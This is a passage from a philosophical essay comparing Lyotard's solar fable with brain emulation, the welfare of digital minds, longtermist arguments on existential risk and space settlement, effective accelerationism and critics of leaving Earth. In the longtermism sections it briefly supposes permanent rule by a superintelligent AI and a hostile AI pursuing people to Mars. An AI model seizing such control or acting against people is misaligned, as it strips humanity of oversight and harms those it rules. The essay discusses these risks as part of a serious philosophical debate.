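"She" first asks for a perception that never takes in everything at once, and the copy has it. Sandberg and Bostrom even suggest giving the simulated eye a sharp centre and a coarser edge to save computing power. The copied novelist would turn towards a blurred shape by the door and expect it to have another side. That expectation belongs to the novelist's brain, so the copy would have it even if nobody had programmed the other side. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that a person would probably find a merely adequate environment confining, but a convincing simulation or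 a robot body would mostly solve this.

Next, the novelist writes, holding back the easy phrase and waiting for a better one. This requires remembering the phrases and the sentence so far, so the copy's connections must be able to change. Eon's fly could not do this. But Zanichelli and colleagues count fully changeable connections among the minimum requirements for an emulation, so a faithful copy could, and it would find writing painful if the original did.

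Desire is the hardest case, because "She" traces it to a sexual difference that affects people without their remembering how. The engineers' ignorance helps here, because they do not choose which memories to keep and so also copy the effects of experiences that left no memory. The simulated body can supply the relevant hormones. Some traces might lie outside the brain, since the spinal cord learns too. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that a copy without its own cord might need months to regain control of its body. That is a reason to scan more of the nervous system, which they think would add very little work.

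So if structure is enough, the copy has everything "She" asks for. If it is not enough, uploading fails, but not for her reason. Hogue mentions two well-known reasons of this kind. John Searle imagines a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but understands nothing, and concludes that running the right program does not produce understanding. David Chalmers imagines "zombies", physically identical to people but without consciousness. Zombies are less damaging to the case for uploading than Hogue suggests, because Chalmers argues only that they are conceivable, and has defended the view that in the actual world a system with the same functional organisation as a brain would have the same experiences.

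Searle's objection would apply to the copied novelist no matter how much she suffered, or seemed to suffer, over her sentences. Lyotard's "She" has no such objection in principle, since she tells "He" to go ahead and try.

Her argument is stronger once somebody starts editing the copy, which Moravec expects people to do almost at once. An uploaded mind that runs a thousand times faster would be bored most of the time, so one of the first changes he recommends is to delay the onset of boredom. The mind could then work comfortably on very long problems. "She" might accept the longer attention span, because she describes thinking as patience, but she would reject the comfort. On her account, a mind that feels no pull towards the easy answer is not being patient, because it has nothing to resist.

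Moravec's shared memories would cause a further problem, because two minds that can merge whatever they like no longer have to find words for what the other does not know. Roderick thought that this effort made their difference productive. Moravec seems to have seen how far such changes could go. According to Filiss's *Uploading*, he wrote in *Extropy* in 1993 that the resulting mind could "in no sense be considered any longer human".

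Sandberg and Bostrom expect copyable brains to have an immense economic impact. An employer that ran thousands of copies of a good programmer would save money by editing out whatever did not help with the programming. Lyotard's worry about performance as the only measure applies most directly here. It applies equally to minds that engineers build from scratch, which never had hunger or a childhood to remove.

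### Whether a digital mind should suffer

"She" requires a thinking machine to suffer, which people concerned with the welfare of digital minds want to prevent. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Metzinger feared that people might cause an explosion of suffering in machines before they understood what they were doing.

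More recent proposals are less strict. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), by Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, would let organisations try to build conscious systems only if the work helped significantly with aims such as preventing the mistreatment of such systems, and safeguards kept the risk of suffering low. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare.

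Brain emulation raises the same concern. Sandberg and Bostrom thought people might one day extend animal welfare to emulated animals. In 2026 some people were already uneasy about what others were doing to the virtual flies, and one suggested it amounted to torture. Mineault answers that virtual fly brains are not conscious, which seems right for models this crude. That will be harder to claim about a better model, particularly one that can remember what happened to it.

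The conflict with "She" is smaller if she uses "suffering" to mean only a structure of waiting. On Metzinger's account, a system suffers only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, and experiences a bad state as its own without being able to step back from it. A machine could wait for the right word without meeting any of these conditions. But if she means felt pain, the two demands are incompatible. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation may not need the pain of inflammation, which they call "unnecessary verisimilitude". She could agree to that, since that pain is not what makes people think, but she could not agree to remove the discomfort of thinking.

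Ansell Pearson would probably take her side. Following Nietzsche, he accuses transhumanists of being unable to affirm a life that includes suffering and death, and of looking for a better world elsewhere, as Christians did. But affirming one's own pain is different from causing someone else pain. The copied novelist would at least remember agreeing to the operation, and could ask the engineers for changes if it became unbearable. A mind that engineers built from scratch to satisfy "She" would not have agreed to anything, and its makers would have a reason to refuse if it asked them to stop the pain.

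## Longtermism and the settlement of space, 2003 to 2026

Longtermists have their own reasons to ask whether anyone can build a digital mind and whether its life would be worth living. If digital minds are possible, they could outnumber all the biological people who ever live. Many longtermists also hope that civilisation will spread to other stars, so the future they describe looks much like the end of Lyotard's fable. Critics have linked longtermism to transhumanism and space expansion, as the essay *Philosophy Against the Present* does, but nobody seems to have published a comparison that names both longtermism and Lyotard, so any comparison has to work from the texts themselves.

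### The argument and its numbers

Bostrom (2003) opens *Astronomical Waste* in language that would fit the fable. Suns are heating empty rooms, he writes, and "our great common endowment of negentropy" is turning into entropy. He then estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, more than 10¹³ potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. If the stars powered computers instead, each could yield 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, so the loss would rise to roughly 10²⁹ simulated lives per second.

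Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than speed, even though this argument seems to favour going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, should therefore care far more about whether civilisation reaches the stars than about when it does. Bostrom defines existential risk as a threat to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to ruin its potential permanently, and he calculates that cutting this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

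In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom makes the case with a much smaller future, without space settlement or digital minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by even one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save a hundred million (10⁸) lives on average.

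Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue more generally that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They answer the objection that the effects of what we do now will fade by arguing that some conditions last extremely long once the world enters them. If we can change the odds of entering such a condition, the effect will not fade. Extinction is the clearest example, and rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, since software can copy itself indefinitely and does not age.

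They apply this to AI safety research. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Each $100 then lowers the total risk by 10⁻¹². That is worth a trillion lives on their main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, and a hundred lives on an estimate of 10¹⁴, which covers only life on Earth. The same $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives.

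*Philosophy Against the Present* objects that calculations like this make researchers' guesses look objective. The two probabilities are guesses, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard evidence for them. But even on the Earth-only estimate, their result would have to be about 4,000 times too high for bednets to do better. A more serious worry is that spending on AI safety might do no good or even do harm, because being wrong about whether it helps matters more than being wrong about how much. Greaves and MacAskill also say that their case depends on how neglected the field was when they wrote.

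### How much depends on digital minds

"She" objects only to minds without a suitable body, so it matters how much of the longtermist total consists of such minds. Greaves and MacAskill give these estimates of the number of future lives:

| Extent of civilisation | Without digital minds | With digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

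Settling the Milky Way multiplies the Earth total by 10²² even if everyone remains biological. Digital minds multiply it again by between a thousand and a billion, depending on how far civilisation spreads. So most of the increase comes from space. If "She" convinced a longtermist that no digital mind could think, a one-in-a-thousand chance that biological people fill the Solar System would still give the main estimate of 10²⁴.

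She would also do some damage indirectly. Greaves and MacAskill note that digital beings could survive long voyages and strange environments much more easily than we can, so the Milky Way becomes much harder to reach without them.

Space settlement also matters more to some longtermist causes than to others. Finishing the search for very large asteroids would be worth 300,000 lives per $100 on the main estimate but only 0.00003 on the Earth-only one, far worse than bednets. Preventing pandemics would be worth 0.02 lives per $100 on the Earth-only estimate, slightly worse than bednets. Only AI spending clearly beats bednets without space settlement, and its estimate has the weakest evidence.

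### Comparison with the solar fable

The fable is about what drives research, whereas longtermism is about what people owe to future beings and would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. Longtermists also need not claim, as "He" does, that all research serves one end. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of longtermism, but leave open whether a more expansive one is true.

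The deadlines are also very different. Greaves and MacAskill use the death of the sun mainly to estimate how long a civilisation in the Solar System could last, and they want to reduce the risks of this century. A longtermist could reasonably leave the problem of the sun's death to later generations, who will know more about it.

Those generations might not even have to leave. Woodward cites astronomers who suggest that, as the sun grows hotter, people could widen the Earth's orbit by repeatedly steering an asteroid past the planet. This would help the whole biosphere, whereas space "life rafts" would hold only a small fraction of humanity. It would not work forever, but it shows that the fable moves too quickly from the aging of the sun to the need for a new kind of body.

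The most important difference between Lyotard's fable and Bostrom's argument is what has value in each. In the fable, complexity survives and nobody asks whether its survival is good for anyone. Bostrom treats negentropy as a raw material, useful because a civilisation could turn it into worthwhile lives. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he imagines a future full of intricate and intelligent structures in which nobody is conscious, and calls it "a Disneyland without children". He considers that future a disaster, although it would be a success by the fable's standard.

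Bostrom's concern that someone be there to benefit comes close to the fear "She" has about the ghost of thought that might survive the sun. But "She" wants a mind that can suffer and desire, so a contented digital mind with no urge to think anything new might satisfy him and not her. Still, *Astronomical Waste* allows for ideas of welfare that include noble character, individual expression and aesthetic appreciation. A longtermist could therefore accept her account of thinking and give more weight to minds that fit it.

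In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that biological minds occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds, and that intuitions based on human nature need not hold for other minds. This is a fair reply to her habit of treating the human body as the only model, but it doesn't establish which other possible minds would be worth creating.

Lyotard's fear that unproductive people would come to look superfluous has a closer match among longtermists. In a 2013 dissertation, Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist, argued that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. According to *Philosophy Against the Present*, his reason was that people in rich countries are more innovative and productive and so do more for later generations. Beckstead was ranking rescues and did not propose to abandon anyone, but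 he still ranked living people by what they contribute to something else, which is what Lyotard objected to.

*The toxic ideology of longtermism* takes the complaint further, arguing that such large stakes could justify almost any means, including the deaths of millions. Greaves and MacAskill compare near-future benefits with the far-future benefits available "without net near-future harm", so their case does not rely on sacrificing the present. This answers the objection only in part, because a policy can harm some people badly without causing net harm.

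### Survival is not enough

In January 2026, the research group Forethought published *Beyond Existential Risk*, a longtermist criticism of Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In one example, a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% worse by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet Bostrom's rule favours the government.

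The example matters because decisions made this century might be permanent. People could soon decide who controls advanced AI, what rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space. One proposal in the paper is a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there, so that nobody claims them before people have thought about how to use them. This is the clearest difference from Lyotard's fable, in which nothing is allowed to slow the departure from Earth.

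### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, fits the fable much better. Its founders, who include the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argue that thermodynamics favours systems that capture and use more energy. They see life, capitalism and AI as successive results of this tendency, want people to speed it up, and do not mind if intelligence stops being biological. Lyotard told almost the same story to make people reflect on it, whereas the accelerationists recommend it. Woodward's objection to deriving values from physics therefore applies to them directly, since a tendency in nature may be one we ought to resist. But they also say they want to preserve consciousness, so they too value something besides complexity.

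Effective accelerationism took part of its name and outlook from the philosopher Nick Land, who celebrated capitalism as an inhuman force. *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude* contrasts Land's position with Lyotard's two inhumans. It also includes the philosopher Reza Negarestani's complaint that Land starts by hating authority and ends by invoking whatever lies outside human understanding as the final authority. Effective accelerationists invoke thermodynamics in a similar way.

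A person can favour speed without accepting any of this. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that utilitarians who care only about people who exist now, or will exist anyway, have a reason to hurry, because people alive today will otherwise die before advanced technology can help them. He returned to this view in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence and found that quite high risks of catastrophe could be worth accepting. The disagreement is about whose lives count, which physics cannot settle.

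### The heat death of the universe

In *Nihil Unbound* (2007), Ray Brassier argues that escaping the sun's death would only postpone the end. Woodward explains that, for Brassier, thought cannot survive the heat death of the universe, when entropy will have made organised matter impossible. Brassier puts this a trillion trillion trillion years away.

Brassier uses it in a dispute about knowledge. Many philosophers since Kant have held that we can know things only as they are for us, never as they are apart from any thinker. Quentin Meillassoux objected that science describes events that happened before there were thinkers, such as the formation of the Earth. Brassier finds this objection too weak, because a philosopher can always say that the distant past exists for those who think about it now. He believes extinction is different, because it turns thought into one more perishable object.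 Since we already know that extinction will happen, Brassier concludes that in a sense everything is dead already. He welcomes this conclusion and has no wish to restore meaning to life.

Woodward answers on Lyotard's behalf that Brassier treats the pursuit of knowledge as the only kind of reasoning. For Lyotard, ethical and aesthetic thinking have their own standards, and no common measure would let us overrule them with physics. We have to take the science seriously and still judge for ourselves what it means for our lives.

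This seems right, and Brassier's argument is in any case a bigger problem for "He" than for longtermists. If everything is futile once thought stops for good, as "He" believes, then the heat death makes the exodus futile too. Longtermists add up the value of lives while they last. The longest future in Greaves and MacAskill's table runs for ten trillion years, a tiny fraction of Brassier's figure. The lives in that future would be no less worth living because they ended.

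### Musk, Longo and Tabas on leaving Earth

Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, sometimes sounds like "He". In a Fox News interview in May 2025, Musk said that the expanding sun would eventually destroy all life on Earth and described Mars as life insurance. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* reports that Musk called MacAskill's 2022 book "a close match for my philosophy".

Settling Mars would do little to help humanity survive the death of the sun, since Mars orbits the same sun. Musk more often argues that some disaster will eventually strike any species that stays on a single planet. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord agrees that spreading out would help if disasters strike each settlement independently. That is plausible for asteroids, but a hostile AI could presumably follow people to Mars.

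Longo, in *The Inhuman, All Too Human*, brings the fable's deadline forward to ecological collapse and the exhaustion of energy supplies. Techno-capitalism must build an intelligence that can leave Earth before then. In the 1980s, Longo argues, the system relied on the expectation of unlimited growth and could promise everyone self-realisation. Now that people know resources are limited, it selects the few who serve it best. People compete for attention and credit by turning themselves into personal brands on digital platforms. In Longo's account, this helps to develop the artificial mind that will replace them, although they think they are working for themselves.

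Longo calls this a fable too. As a claim about the world it has the same weakness, because much social media activity does nothing for AI. But it puts Lyotard's story on a longtermist timetable. Longo is also suspicious of debates about AI regulation, where each group tries to build in its own morals and shut out its opponents. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes spreading power and postponing permanent decisions to prevent much the same thing. Longo hopes instead that people will stop trying to master the world and see themselves as parts of a network that nobody controls, an idea Lyotard explored in the 1985 exhibition *Les Immatériaux*.

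Tabas, in *[To] the last [be] human*, attacks MacAskill's moral case for settling space more directly. If more happy lives always make the world better, then a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that lives very well. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and Tabas accuses MacAskill of embracing it. Tabas goes too far in saying that MacAskill's case would hold even if everyone in the future had the worst life imaginable, since lives worse than not existing would lower total well-being. The case could still hold, though, if their lives were only slightly good.

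MacAskill replies that the conclusion is less repugnant than it first seems. Other longtermists do not need to accept it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case holds under several different assumptions about population ethics, and *Beyond Existential Risk* claims that longtermism requires neither utilitarianism nor adding up welfare.

Tabas also doubts that the people counted in these sums would live as we do. After Scott Kelly spent a year on the International Space Station, scientists compared him with his identical twin, who had stayed on Earth. Christopher Mason, one of the scientists, concluded that even a trip to Mars would require engineering protections into astronauts' bodies. Tabas grants that better technology might let us keep our bodies, but thinks many advocates of space settlement would happily give them up.

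Finally, Tabas suggests that a life or a civilisation may need an end if anyone is to judge whether it went well. This is a reasonable worry about people who want to live forever, but less of a problem for space settlement, because mortal people could live in a civilisation that lasts trillions of years. Tabas does not rule that out, and asks only that anyone who argues for leaving Earth show that it would be good for finite, vulnerable beings like us.
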